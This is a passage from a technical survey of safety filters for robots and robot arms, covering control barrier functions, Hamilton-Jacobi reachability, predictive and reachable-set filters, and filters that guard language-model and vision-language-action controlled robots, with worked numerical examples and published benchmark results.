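Using the distance as $h$ also creates a purely algebraic problem when the command is an acceleration. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the filter cannot enforce the condition if the command doesn't appear in the rate of change of $h$. Acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterward. The standard solution is a higher-order barrier, which treats the speed limit as a second barrier function and limits how fast that function may fall. For the gripper this function is $2h - v$, whose rate of change includes the command. This lets the filter control $h$, but it doesn't increase the braking available to the arm. At 0.30 m and 0.40 m/s, the condition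 requires braking at 0.8 m/s², the same braking that the arm could not deliver earlier.

The right value of $a$ may also depend on the cargo. The full kettle spills at about 2.5 m/s², so an arm carrying it should use either that figure or the deceleration its motors can deliver, whichever is smaller. Available braking also varies with the arm's posture and load, so $a$ has to be a value the arm can always achieve.

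School physics is enough to find a barrier function for a gripper on a straight line, but finding one for most machines is hard, and some researchers have turned to language models for help. In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) collected 100 mathematical systems and had language models propose a barrier function for each. Their software tested each proposal on 5,000 sample points, then tried to prove it with a solver and returned any counterexample to the model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the full procedure, while ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46. Newer models may well do better. The solver matters more than the success rate because it rejects wrong proposals before anyone relies on them.

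However, the results may not carry over to a robot arm. The systems have between one and eight state variables, while a seven-joint arm has 14, counting joint positions and speeds. In a controlled example that Taheri and colleagues present in detail, the commands also have no limits, so the difficulty seen with the gripper does not arise.

### Several constraints at once

A robot needs a barrier function for every pair of body part and obstacle. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) presents a filter that keeps a simulated car between two road edges. Three circles cover the car, and each circle has one barrier function per edge. All six functions go into the same QP, along with the limits on acceleration and steering, and the filter runs at up to 40 Hz.

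The circles show a trade-off that also applies to arms. To cover a rectangle of length $\ell$ and width $w$ with $n$ circles, each needs a radius of

$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\ell}{2n}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Three spheres in a row that cover a forearm 40 cm long and 10 cm wide stick out 3.3 cm beyond its sides, which would keep the arm out of some gaps it could fit through. Six spheres stick out only 1 cm but double the number of constraints.

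Xu and colleagues also had to replace the ordinary distance to a jagged road edge with a smooth function, as the theory requires, because the slope of that distance changes abruptly at corners. Shapes from a camera cause the same problem and are usually noisy as well.

Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the gripper is 0.15 m from a shelf, and a person's hand 0.20 m behind the gripper is moving toward it at 0.50 m/s. The designer has set a minimum distance of 0.10 m for both, and $\alpha$ is 2 again. The shelf constraint limits the gripper to 0.10 m/s toward the shelf, but the hand constraint requires it to move toward the shelf at 0.30 m/s or more. No speed satisfies both, so the QP is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

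If an arm can stop at once, stationary obstacles cannot cause this conflict, because standing still satisfies every distance constraint. Conflicts appear when something else moves, the motors are limited, or two hazards require different motions, such as hard braking for the cupboard and gentle braking for the kettle.

### Slack variables

One way to get an answer from an infeasible QP is to add slack variables. A slack variable is a number $\delta \ge 0$ that loosens a constraint, and the optimization adds a large penalty times $\delta^2$ to the quantity it minimizes. If the constraints for the shelf and the hand each get a slack variable with the same large penalty, the QP violates both by the same amount, and the gripper moves toward the shelf at 0.20 m/s. If the penalty for the hand is nine times as high, the speed is 0.28 m/s. The penalties determine how much of the shelf's safety margin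 the robot gives up to protect a person, and the designer has to choose them before any such situation arises.

Slack on a safety constraint removes the guarantee whenever the slack is above zero, because $h$ may then fall faster than the proof allows. Garg and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which only the constraint for progress toward the goal has slack, while the safety constraints stay strict. When the two conflict, the robot is delayed but remains in the safe set. If a builder adds slack to safety constraints, the software should record every use, because a robot that regularly needs it is regularly operating outside its guarantee.

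It is better to find infeasible states before the robot runs. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for doing this in machines with linear dynamics and flat constraint boundaries. The test can certify that, from a given region, the QP will continue to have a solution within the motor limits. It also identifies conflicts that cannot be removed by adjusting the filter's final gain, a constant that plays the role of $\alpha$. One of the paper's examples is an object controlled by commanding its acceleration, like the gripper with limited braking. A complete arm has nonlinear dynamics, so the test would apply to it only through a simplified model.

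### Sampled time

The proof that $h$ stays positive assumes that the filter acts continuously. A computer updates the command at intervals and holds it in between. If the gripper holds the highest permitted speed $\alpha h$ for a time $\Delta t$, then

$$h_{\text{next}} = (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h.$$

At 45 updates a second and $\alpha = 2$, $h$ shrinks by about 4 percent per update, which is harmless. At one update every 0.6 seconds, $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is 1.2 and $h$ turns negative. The gripper at 0.30 m would travel 24 cm before the next update and end up 4 cm past the limit.

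This matters for VLAs that output actions in batches. If the filter checked OpenVLA-OFT's eight actions only once per batch, every 400 milliseconds, $\alpha\,\Delta t$ would be 0.8, close to the point where the gripper oversteps. With the slowed arm's interval of 1.6 seconds, $\alpha\,\Delta t$ would be 3.2. The filter should check each action just before the arm executes it.

Designers can also write the condition for sampled time from the start. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a number $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the largest fraction of $h$ that the robot may use up in one update. A small $s$ makes the filter intervene early, while $s = 1$ allows any command that keeps $h$ at zero or above at the next update. For the gripper, $s = 1$ can be far too permissive. At 0.30 m and 45 Hz, it would allow an approach at 9 m/s, which assumes the gripper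 can stop instantly 22 milliseconds later.

Xu and colleagues put the interval directly into their constraint, which for the car reads

$$\Delta t\,\dot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2\,\ddot h + \alpha(h) \ge \gamma\,\Delta t^3.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a tuning constant, unrelated to the one in SafeVLA's training, and $\alpha(h)$ is an increasing function that replaces the constant times $h$. The first two terms estimate how much $h$ will change before the next update, including the effect of the acceleration command. The term on the right adds a margin of the same order as the error in that estimate.

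### When the QP has no solution

If the solver finds no permitted command, or doesn't finish in time, the software still has to send the motors a command. Repeating the last one would keep the gripper moving at a speed that may no longer be safe. Passing the nominal command through would bypass the filter when it is most likely to be needed. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback in advance and show that it works from the states where the robot might need it.

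With the braking barrier and a single stationary obstacle, full braking keeps $h_b$ from falling, so it is a sound fallback from any state in the safe set, even if the solver crashes. Braking is a weaker fallback when other things are moving. If the gripper between the shelf and the hand stops, the hand crosses the 0.10 m limit after 0.2 seconds and reaches the gripper after 0.4 seconds. Stopping at least removes the robot's own speed from the collision. A humanoid that stops suddenly in mid-step may fall.

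The QP can't find the sideways escape that a person in the gripper's position would probably take, even in three dimensions, because moving sideways does not immediately change the distance to either the shelf or the hand. Garg and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of barrier filters, which choose the best command for the present instant without accounting for what follows. The same weakness can leave a robot stuck at a boundary even when the QP has a solution because, as *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows, a filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have.

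A separate backup policy can look further ahead. Kushwaha and Biron describe a filter whose backup policy comes from reinforcement learning designed to withstand model errors, but they list infeasible QPs and deadlock among the open problems for learning systems that rely on barrier filters. A learned backup also needs its own safety proof, because it takes over in the states where the barrier condition no longer protects the robot.

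## Checking ahead with reachable sets

A barrier filter judges each command by its immediate effect, so someone must work out in advance which states leave the robot enough room to recover. For the gripper, this took only the braking-distance formula, but for most machines nobody has such a formula. Other filters compute where the robot could go next, before it runs or while it moves.

### Finding the states that are already lost

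Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns a number $V$, called the value, to every state. If $\ell(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, then $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on, provided it uses the best possible commands:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{commands}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(x(t)).$$

If a state has a negative value, the robot will break the limit whatever it does. For a gripper that must stay 0.10 m from an object, $\ell = d - 0.10$. If the gripper is 0.30 m away, approaching at 0.40 m/s, and can brake at 0.3 m/s², the margin $\ell$ is 0.20 m but the value $V$ is about −0.07 m, because the gripper would overrun the limit by that distance even under full braking. While the gripper is approaching, $V$ is the same as the braking barrier $h_b$. The advantage of $V$ is that a computer can find it when nobody knows the formula.

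To do so, the software divides the range of each state variable into a grid and begins with $V = \ell$ at every grid point. It then repeats the update

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V\big(x_{\text{next}}(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

where $x_{\text{next}}$ is the state that follows if the robot applies command $u$. Early on, only states just short of a collision turn negative. States that lead unavoidably to those turn negative next, and the process continues until the values stop changing. The states with $V \ge 0$ then form the largest possible safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid.

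The simplest filter passes the nominal command while $V$ is positive and switches to the safest available command when $V$ reaches zero. For the gripper at 0.40 m/s, the filter changes nothing until 0.37 m, then brakes fully. The braking barrier with $\alpha = 2$ would start to slow it at 0.57 m. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the safest command never lets $V$ fall. A gripper that always used this command could not approach anything, so the filter acts only near the boundary.

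Abrupt switching can make a robot judder when the policy keeps steering it toward the boundary. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) presents a smoother version. At the boundary, it picks the command closest to the nominal one among those that keep $V$ at zero.

A filter that waits until the boundary can also brake too late. If it updates every 0.1 seconds and the gripper is just outside 0.37 m at one update, the gripper travels another 4 cm before the filter can apply full braking. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* moves the takeover point outward by the most that $V$ could fall in one interval under the worst command. For the gripper, this is about 8 cm if it can accelerate as hard as it brakes.

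In the paper's simulations, a wheeled robot drove at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, under a controller that ignored them. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, 5 to 11 of 100 runs were safe with the ordinary boundary, compared with 67 to 86 with the expanded one. The paper includes a proof that the expansion prevents late takeovers, and it attributes the remaining violations to the value function, which is computed as if the safe command could change continuously once the filter has taken over.

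### What the grid costs

In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on a simulated car with five state variables. The car had to stay on a small track and within limits on its speed, turning rate and acceleration. The filter with the grid-computed safe set had no collisions in 100 trials. Two standard recipes for building a barrier by hand were safe in 68 and 86 percent of trials, and the car also made less progress around the track with them. Both recipes assume motors without limits, and in their trials the filter did not enforce the limits on acceleration. Wang and colleagues note that including motor limits makes a barrier much harder to design. They give other reasons for the failures: one barrier accounted only for the edge of the track, and the other combined several barriers without a guarantee that the result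 was valid.

The grid for this small car had 159 million points. Each additional variable multiplies that number, and Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, so a grid with only ten values for each would have $10^{14}$ points. Recomputing the grid when an obstacle moves is also slow. The fastest example they cite used a specialized chip to solve a four-variable problem four times a second.

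A designer can avoid this problem by computing $V$ for a simpler model and having another controller make the full machine follow it. Wang and colleagues did this for a seven-variable race car, using a four-variable model. The car was safe in 98 percent of trials, and in all of them after they added a small buffer. For an arm, the simple model could be the hand alone, with six variables for its position and velocity in three dimensions, but that would leave the elbow unprotected.

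A neural network can also approximate $V$ without a grid. In the five-variable test, the networks were safe in 99 to 100 percent of trials and took from under an hour to about twelve hours to train. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) trains a network to predict the value function from a four-legged robot's laser scan, so the filter can adapt to obstacles the robot meets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the idea to learned summaries of camera images. Using a network gives up the safety guarantee, because an error in its output can make a state look safe when the robot can no longer avoid failure.

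### Keeping a way out

A predictive safety filter needs no map of all the safe states. At every step it looks for a backup plan that begins with a command close to the nominal one and ends somewhere known to be safe. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets this up as an optimization problem. In simplified form, the filter chooses a sequence of commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

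$$\min\ \|u_0 - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S,$$

where $X$ and $U$ contain the states and commands within the limits, and $S$ is the safe terminal set. For the gripper, $S$ could be every state at rest at least 0.10 m from the object. The robot executes only $u_0$, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step.

If the solver finds no new plan, the robot continues with the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set, so a failed search does not leave the robot without a command. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses the same rule for linear models.

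The filter can also find maneuvers that a barrier filter misses, such as moving the gripper sideways when it is caught between the shelf and the approaching hand. It can plan several steps ahead, including the sideways move and what follows, provided it has a forecast of the hand's motion. New obstacles are also easier to handle, because the software only has to add them to $X$ before the next search.

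The solver has to do all of this while the robot is moving. The gripper needs 1.33 seconds to brake from 0.40 m/s, so a plan that covers the full stop has 60 steps at 45 Hz. For seven joints, the solver would have to find 420 numbers at every step, compared with seven for the barrier's quadratic program (QP). A shorter plan takes less computation but limits the robot's speed. With a half-second plan, the gripper could never move faster than 0.15 m/s, because it couldn't stop from a higher speed before the plan ends.

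The guarantee depends on the model that predicts the states. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

### Enclosing every possible motion

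Forward reachability checks an existing plan. The software computes the reachable set for each step, allowing for noise and model error, and rejects the plan if any of these sets touches an obstacle. Suppose the filter's estimate of a robot's position is accurate to within 1 cm, and each step adds an error of up to 0.5 cm. After ten steps the robot could be up to 6 cm from its planned position, so the plan needs at least that much clearance at that point.

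In more dimensions, a common choice of shape is the *zonotope*, which consists of a center and a list of line segments:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; |\beta_i| \le 1 \,\}.$$

The columns of $G$ are the segments. Two of them give a parallelogram in the plane, and three can give a hexagon. To add two sources of uncertainty, the software adds their centers and joins their lists of segments. This takes little computation, and Wang and colleagues note that the amount grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. However, the shape has to enclose every possible state, so it usually contains some impossible ones too. This excess can build up from step to step, so a long plan may fail the check even though it is safe.

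| Filter | Work before the robot runs | Work at each step | Preferable to a barrier when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Compute $V$ on a grid, for up to about six variables | Look up $V$ and its slope | The model is small and known, the motors have tight limits, and the surroundings stay the same |
| Predictive | Find a safe terminal set, such as standing still | Search for a whole backup plan | Obstacles or limits change, or escape takes several steps |
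| Forward reachable set | Bound the noise and model error | Enclose each step of a plan and test it against every obstacle | A planner proposes several steps at once, or only data describe the robot |

If a designer already has a barrier function that respects the motor limits, the barrier filter is usually the better choice, because its QP is small and needs no forecast.

### GPT-4o at the wheel

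In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues put a forward-reachability filter between a language model and a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the robot's position and heading, its laser readings and the distance to the goal, and returned a three-step plan. Each step specified a forward speed and a turning rate, so the language model wrote the nominal commands itself, with no vision-language-action model (VLA) in between.

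The filter has no equations for the robot, so it relies on 600 steps of noisy driving that the researchers recorded beforehand in an empty space. For each step of a plan, the software fits a linear model to these data and uses it to compute the next reachable set. It then enlarges the set to account for the noise, the range of the linear model's errors on the recorded data, and situations that the data missed.

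The last margin is $L\delta/2$ in each direction. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the next state can change per unit change in the current state or command, and $\delta$ is the greatest possible distance between any situation and the nearest recorded one. If $L$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.1 m, the set grows by 5 cm on each side at every step. Driving data that cover more situations reduce $\delta$, so the robot can pass closer to obstacles.

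A small optimization problem tests whether each set overlaps an obstacle. If one does, gradient descent changes the speeds and turning rates to separate the two, and the software checks the new plan from the beginning. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot falls back on the last plan that passed. The safety proof relies on every accepted plan ending in a stop. The robot starts out safe, and at each later step it has either a newly checked plan or the rest of an old one.

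Hafez and colleagues timed the check in simulation on an ordinary laptop processor. The times in seconds were:

| Obstacles | 3-step plan | 5-step plan | 10-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

This is between 4.5 and 25 checks a second. No collisions occurred under any of these conditions, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

The researchers also ran GPT-4o with a different filter, LLM-AISF, which decides whether to intervene by looking one step ahead. LLM-AISF required less computation than the reachability filter, but it needed 0.5 m of clearance instead of 0.1 m and still allowed some collisions. A third system, which used a reinforcement-learning policy instead of GPT-4o, needed training and also had collisions. In a separate test, a physical JetRacer model car reached its goal among several boxes, but ten motion-capture cameras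 tracked its position, which is far better tracking than a household robot would have.

The robots were slow. The filter limited the first step of each plan to 0.1 m/s and later steps to 0.5 m/s. A robot normally executes only the first step before it gets a new plan, so it would seldom have gone faster than 0.1 m/s.

### The premises

The proof by Hafez and colleagues holds only under these conditions:

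- Obstacles do not move during a run.
- The robot senses all of them at once and has their exact shapes.
- It can brake to rest within a known number of steps and stay there.
- The noise has a known bound, and the robot behaves the same way wherever it is.
- The recorded data are sufficient to bound $L$ and $\delta$, and the bounds still hold when the robot is running.

Even the simulated robot had trouble with the second condition. In the house, its laser returned 19 readings across the 90 degrees in front of it, or one every five degrees. At two meters, neighboring beams are 17 cm apart, so a chair leg fits easily between them. Hafez and colleagues point out that a robot with limited sensing can instead rely on a minimum detection distance, calculated from its top speed and braking distance.

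The last condition is hard to verify. Hafez and colleagues estimate $L$ from the recorded driving, and an estimate from a finite number of points can be too low. A heavy load or a wet floor could also make the robot respond in ways that the recording doesn't contain. The reachable sets would then be too small, and the software would not detect the error.

Bad plans, however, do not affect the proof. With some prompt wordings, GPT-4o failed to produce a usable plan. The robot might then never reach its goal, but it would still avoid collisions.

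### Why the check has to outpace the planner

Hafez and colleagues put their system's maximum rate at 1.5 plans a second. They calculated this from OpenAI's usage limits and the prompt's length rather than measuring response times, so the actual rate could be lower. Their procedure checks each plan once, when it arrives. One check is enough when obstacles are stationary, because a plan that passes remains safe until its final stop, even if the next plan never arrives.

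Now suppose that a larger robot drives at 1 m/s and that things around it can move. At 1.5 Hz it covers 0.67 m between plans. If it brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it needs

$$1 \times 0.1 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.35 \text{ m}$$

to stop. A toy rolls into its path 0.50 m ahead, just after a plan has passed the check. If the next check comes with the next plan, the robot hits the toy after half a second, before that plan arrives. With a check that runs continuously on the robot, it stops 15 cm short.

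The check also has to be fast, because an object that appears just after one check starts goes unnoticed until the next one finishes. The delay can therefore be twice the checking time. The table adds 0.02 seconds for sensors and brakes. For the check that waits for a plan, it adds the full 0.1 seconds to the interval between plans.

| Check | Longest delay | Stopping distance from 1 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 0.50 m |
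|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot, 0.04 s each | 0.10 s | 0.35 m | 1.2 m/s |
| On the robot, 0.22 s each | 0.46 s | 0.71 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Once per plan at 1.5 Hz | 0.77 s | 1.02 m | 0.55 m/s |

The two upper rows use the fastest and slowest times that Hafez and colleagues measured. The robot needs more distance if a person is walking toward it at 1.5 m/s. In the top row, the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.9 m in that time, so the two must be at least 1.25 m apart when the person comes into view.

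Gao and colleagues note that one robot can combine slow planning with fast correction as long as their outputs remain consistent. The planner can therefore run on a remote server, where a late reply only delays the task. But a late reply from a remote safety check would lengthen the stopping distance, and no clearance would be large enough to allow for a complete loss of connection. The check and its fallback therefore have to run on the robot's own computer.

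## Giving the filter obstacle shapes from cameras

The filters described so far assume known obstacle positions, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only motion commands. Adding a barrier filter to a VLA therefore requires a second path from the cameras to the filter to supply those positions, and errors on that path misplace the boundary of the safe set.

### From a picture to a barrier

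AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA* (December 2025), works with an existing VLA and needs no retraining. It prepares the barrier at the start of a task:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that can search for any phrase, draws boxes around possible matches. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
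3. Depth readings turn the pixels in the box into points in space. A second depth camera behind the scene adds points on the far side.
4. The software deletes points outside the workspace, then the 20 percent that lie farthest from the center, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points.

At every control step, a quadratic program (QP) then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper.

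Naming only one obstacle lets the gripper touch the object it is supposed to pick up, but the filter then does not prevent collisions with the other objects on the table.

The barrier function $h$ uses a flat plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. It is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, counted as negative if the obstacle reaches through the plane. As long as $h$ is zero or positive, the plane separates the two shapes. For a spherical gripper of radius $r$ and a spherical obstacle of radius $R$, with centers a distance $D$ apart,

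$$h = D\cos\varphi - r - R,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle by which the plane is turned away from facing the obstacle. If both radii are 10 cm and the centers are 40 cm apart, $h$ is 20 cm when the plane faces the obstacle and about 15 cm when it is turned by 30 degrees. A badly turned plane therefore makes the filter too cautious. To avoid this, the QP adjusts the plane's angle along with the gripper's motion.

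With only one constraint, the filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2 percent of the control cycle.

### What AEGIS achieves

To test AEGIS, its developers adapted LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which the arm seldom hits anything, into SafeLIBERO. SafeLIBERO takes 16 tasks from four suites. *Spatial* varies the layout, *Object* varies the target object, *Goal* varies the command, and *Long* chains several subgoals. Each task has one scenario with an everyday object near the target and another with an object directly in the arm's path. Running each of the 32 scenarios 50 times, with the objects in different positions, gives 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can knock something over and still complete the task.

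The VLA was π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. When the robot could move its hand but not turn it, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 percent. With full motion, including rotation, it rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. The results with full motion varied by suite:

| Suite | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
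|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The filter also helped the robot complete its task in three suites. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. In the Long suite, the filter lowered the success rate from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. *VLSA* notes that an arm deflected by the filter can end up in positions that are rare in the policy's training data.

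These figures don't measure how often the robot completed the task without a collision. Given averages of 68.9 percent for avoiding collisions and 67.5 percent for completing tasks, the rate of doing both could be anywhere from 36.4 to 67.5 percent. Three later papers report the combined rate for AEGIS, which they use as a baseline for their own filters: *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), and *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026).

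| Test of AEGIS with full motion | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | 68.9% | 67.5% | not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Agarwal | 69.3% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Park, Hong and colleagues | 64.7% | 62.8% | 47.2% |

The original result holds up well, even though the tests differed. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle and ran it at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz, Agarwal used a different vision-language model, and Park, Hong and colleagues ran only 10 episodes per task. AEGIS completes about half of the tasks safely, while π0.5 without a filter completed 15 percent safely in Agarwal's test and 18 percent in Wilkinson and colleagues'.

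The developers also ran AEGIS on a real arm, in two tasks with two obstacle layouts each. They say the results were consistent with the simulation but give no counts.

### Why collisions remain

The safety theorem for AEGIS assumes that the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. *VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may misplace the obstacle, or the 20 percent cut may remove part of the obstacle, such as the handle of a mug. The forearm and elbow can also hit things, because AEGIS guards only the gripper.

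The collisions seem to have causes besides perception. When Agarwal gave a filter that guarded only the gripper the obstacle's exact shape and motion, collisions still occurred in 21.94 percent of episodes. Guarding more of the arm reduced this to 14.44 percent. The filter also predicts the motion of the arm's links only approximately, and it holds each command for 50 milliseconds, although the proof assumes continuous control.

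Some of the reported collisions are also slight. SafeLIBERO's software reports a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, whether or not the robot touched it. Agarwal found a recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle in 82 percent of the episodes with a reported collision when no filter was used, but in only 48 percent with his filter.

Even so, the room for perception errors is small. AEGIS uses $\alpha = 10$ per second, which allows the gripper to approach at up to $10h$, so at 0.2 m/s it doesn't slow down until it is 2 cm from the limit. In Agarwal's tests, where the ellipsoid was fitted in nearly the same way, its center was typically off by 2.1 cm.

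The ellipsoid's shape makes up for some of this. The smallest ellipsoid around a box reaches $\sqrt{3}$ times as far from the center as the box's faces. Around a milk carton 7 cm wide and 20 cm tall, it sticks out 2.6 cm at the sides and 7.3 cm at the top. This may explain why Agarwal could shift the ellipsoid by 2.5 cm and still keep 92 percent of the reduction in collisions. But the extra volume also blocks free space, so the robot may be unable to grasp an object right beside the carton.

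### Guarding the forearm and following a moving hazard

Agarwal kept AEGIS's barrier function and its method of finding the obstacle, but guarded more of the arm and tracked the obstacle after the start of the task. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds a constraint to the QP. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. On SafeLIBERO, with the obstacle's position fixed at the start, the five ellipsoids reduced the collision rate from 31.31 percent with gripper-only protection to 25.19 percent. The share of tasks completed did not change significantly.

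AEGIS's method of finding an obstacle is too slow to track a moving one. On the laptop in Agarwal's system, naming the hazard took 1.15 seconds and detecting it another 0.46 seconds. A hazard moving at 50 mm/s would travel 8 cm in that time. Agarwal's software therefore finds the hazard only once and then uses *optical flow*, which follows small patches of the object from one picture to the next and takes about 3 milliseconds per update. The software moves the ellipsoid according to the patches' median shift, without changing its size or orientation. It also assumes the hazard stays at the same height, so it will misplace a cup that somebody lifts.

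Agarwal tested the filter in simulation with a hazard that stayed still or moved at 50 mm/s in one of five patterns, including circles, back-and-forth motion and one-way movements of up to 30 cm. Averaged over the six conditions, the filter lowered collisions from 65.62 to 27.27 percent of episodes and raised safe completions from 29.35 to 50.43 percent. AEGIS, which never updated its estimate, had collisions in 35.74 percent and safe completions in 44.90 percent. The difference in collisions was statistically significant, but the difference in safe completions was not.

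Agarwal ran four tasks on a real arm, each four times with the filter and four times without it. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it. Chance would seldom produce such a large difference in contacts. However, a person moved the hazard by hand, so the two sets of runs may not have been equally difficult.

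When the QP has no solution, the software executes the policy's original command, which is a serious weakness in the filter. Agarwal lists safe fallback behaviors as future work.

### How old an estimate can be

Agarwal's software updates the hazard's position every five control steps. At 20 Hz this takes 0.25 seconds, during which a hazard at 50 mm/s moves

$$0.25 \text{ s} \times 50 \text{ mm/s} = 12.5 \text{ mm}.$$

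The ellipsoid is therefore 12.5 mm behind the hazard just before each update. The hand in the shelf example, which approached the gripper at 0.50 m/s, would move 125 mm in the same time.

There is a further error because the QP treats the hazard as stationary. Suppose it moves straight toward the gripper at speed $w$ while the policy keeps pushing the gripper toward it. The filter limits the gripper's own approach to $\alpha h$, but the true distance changes at the rate

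$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha h - w.$$

The distance stops shrinking only at $h = -w/\alpha$. With $w = 50$ mm/s and $\alpha = 10$, this is 5 mm past the limit, even if the filter gets a correct position at every step. With an update every five steps, the gripper ends up about 13 mm past the limit at worst. The designer can enlarge the ellipsoid by 13 mm on all sides. A designer who knows the hazard's speed can instead include it in the constraint, which limits the gripper's approach speed to $\alpha h - w$. The ellipsoid would still have to be larger to cover the movement between updates.

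The age of the estimate mattered less than its accuracy. Agarwal varied the update interval for a hazard that moved 30 cm and then stopped. The collision rate stayed between 22.76 and 24.84 percent for intervals of 1 to 20 control steps, although the hazard can move 5 cm in 20 steps. It rose to 28.37 percent at 40 steps and to 29.97 percent at 80, which is almost the same as with no updates.

Faster updates did not help because the tracker's position was off by 48 to 50 mm no matter how often it ran. Even when the software was given the hazard's true motion, the error was 37 mm, so most of the error probably came from the initial fit. The ellipsoid would have to extend more than 6 cm further on every side to cover both a 50 mm error and the 13 mm from movement, which would close off much of a crowded table.

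Repeating the detection can increase collisions. When Agarwal refitted the ellipsoid for a stationary hazard at regular intervals, collisions rose by 8.81 percentage points because the fitted shape changed between images. For the moving hazard, a check meant to reject false detections also rejected correct ones once the hazard had moved more than 5 cm, and collisions were about as frequent as with a fixed estimate.

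None of this helps if the software tracks the wrong object. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name, so the filter protected a different object. These errors were too rare to affect the average, but they came from the same incorrect phrase for the same object, so a robot that often works near that object could repeat the mistake.

### Mapping everything in view

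A filter that guards against only one named object does not protect the robot from hitting anything else in the scene. Wilkinson and colleagues' system, VLPSA, avoids this by dividing the workspace into small cubes and marking each one as free or occupied. It protects the whole arm and any object the gripper is holding.

The distance to a collection of cubes isn't smooth enough for a barrier function, so VLPSA computes $h$ by solving Poisson's equation in the free space,

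$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f,$$

with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. The designer chooses a negative $f$, which makes $h$ positive wherever there is room. In two dimensions, the solution looks like a rubber sheet fixed to the obstacles and pushed upward everywhere else.

For a point in a gap of width $L$ between two walls, with $f = -2$, the solution is $h = x(L-x)$, where $x$ is the distance to the nearer wall. The barrier condition then limits the speed toward that wall to

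$$v \le \alpha\,\frac{x(L-x)}{L-2x}.$$

Close to the wall, the limit is nearly $\alpha x$, as it would be with the ordinary distance. It grows toward the middle of the gap, and at the center, where $h$ is flat, there is no limit. The designer gets a smooth $h$ without making the filter much stricter or looser near an obstacle.

VLPSA checks a set of points spread over the arm's surface. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points, so no obstacle can pass between the points undetected. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points on a volume that encloses the object.

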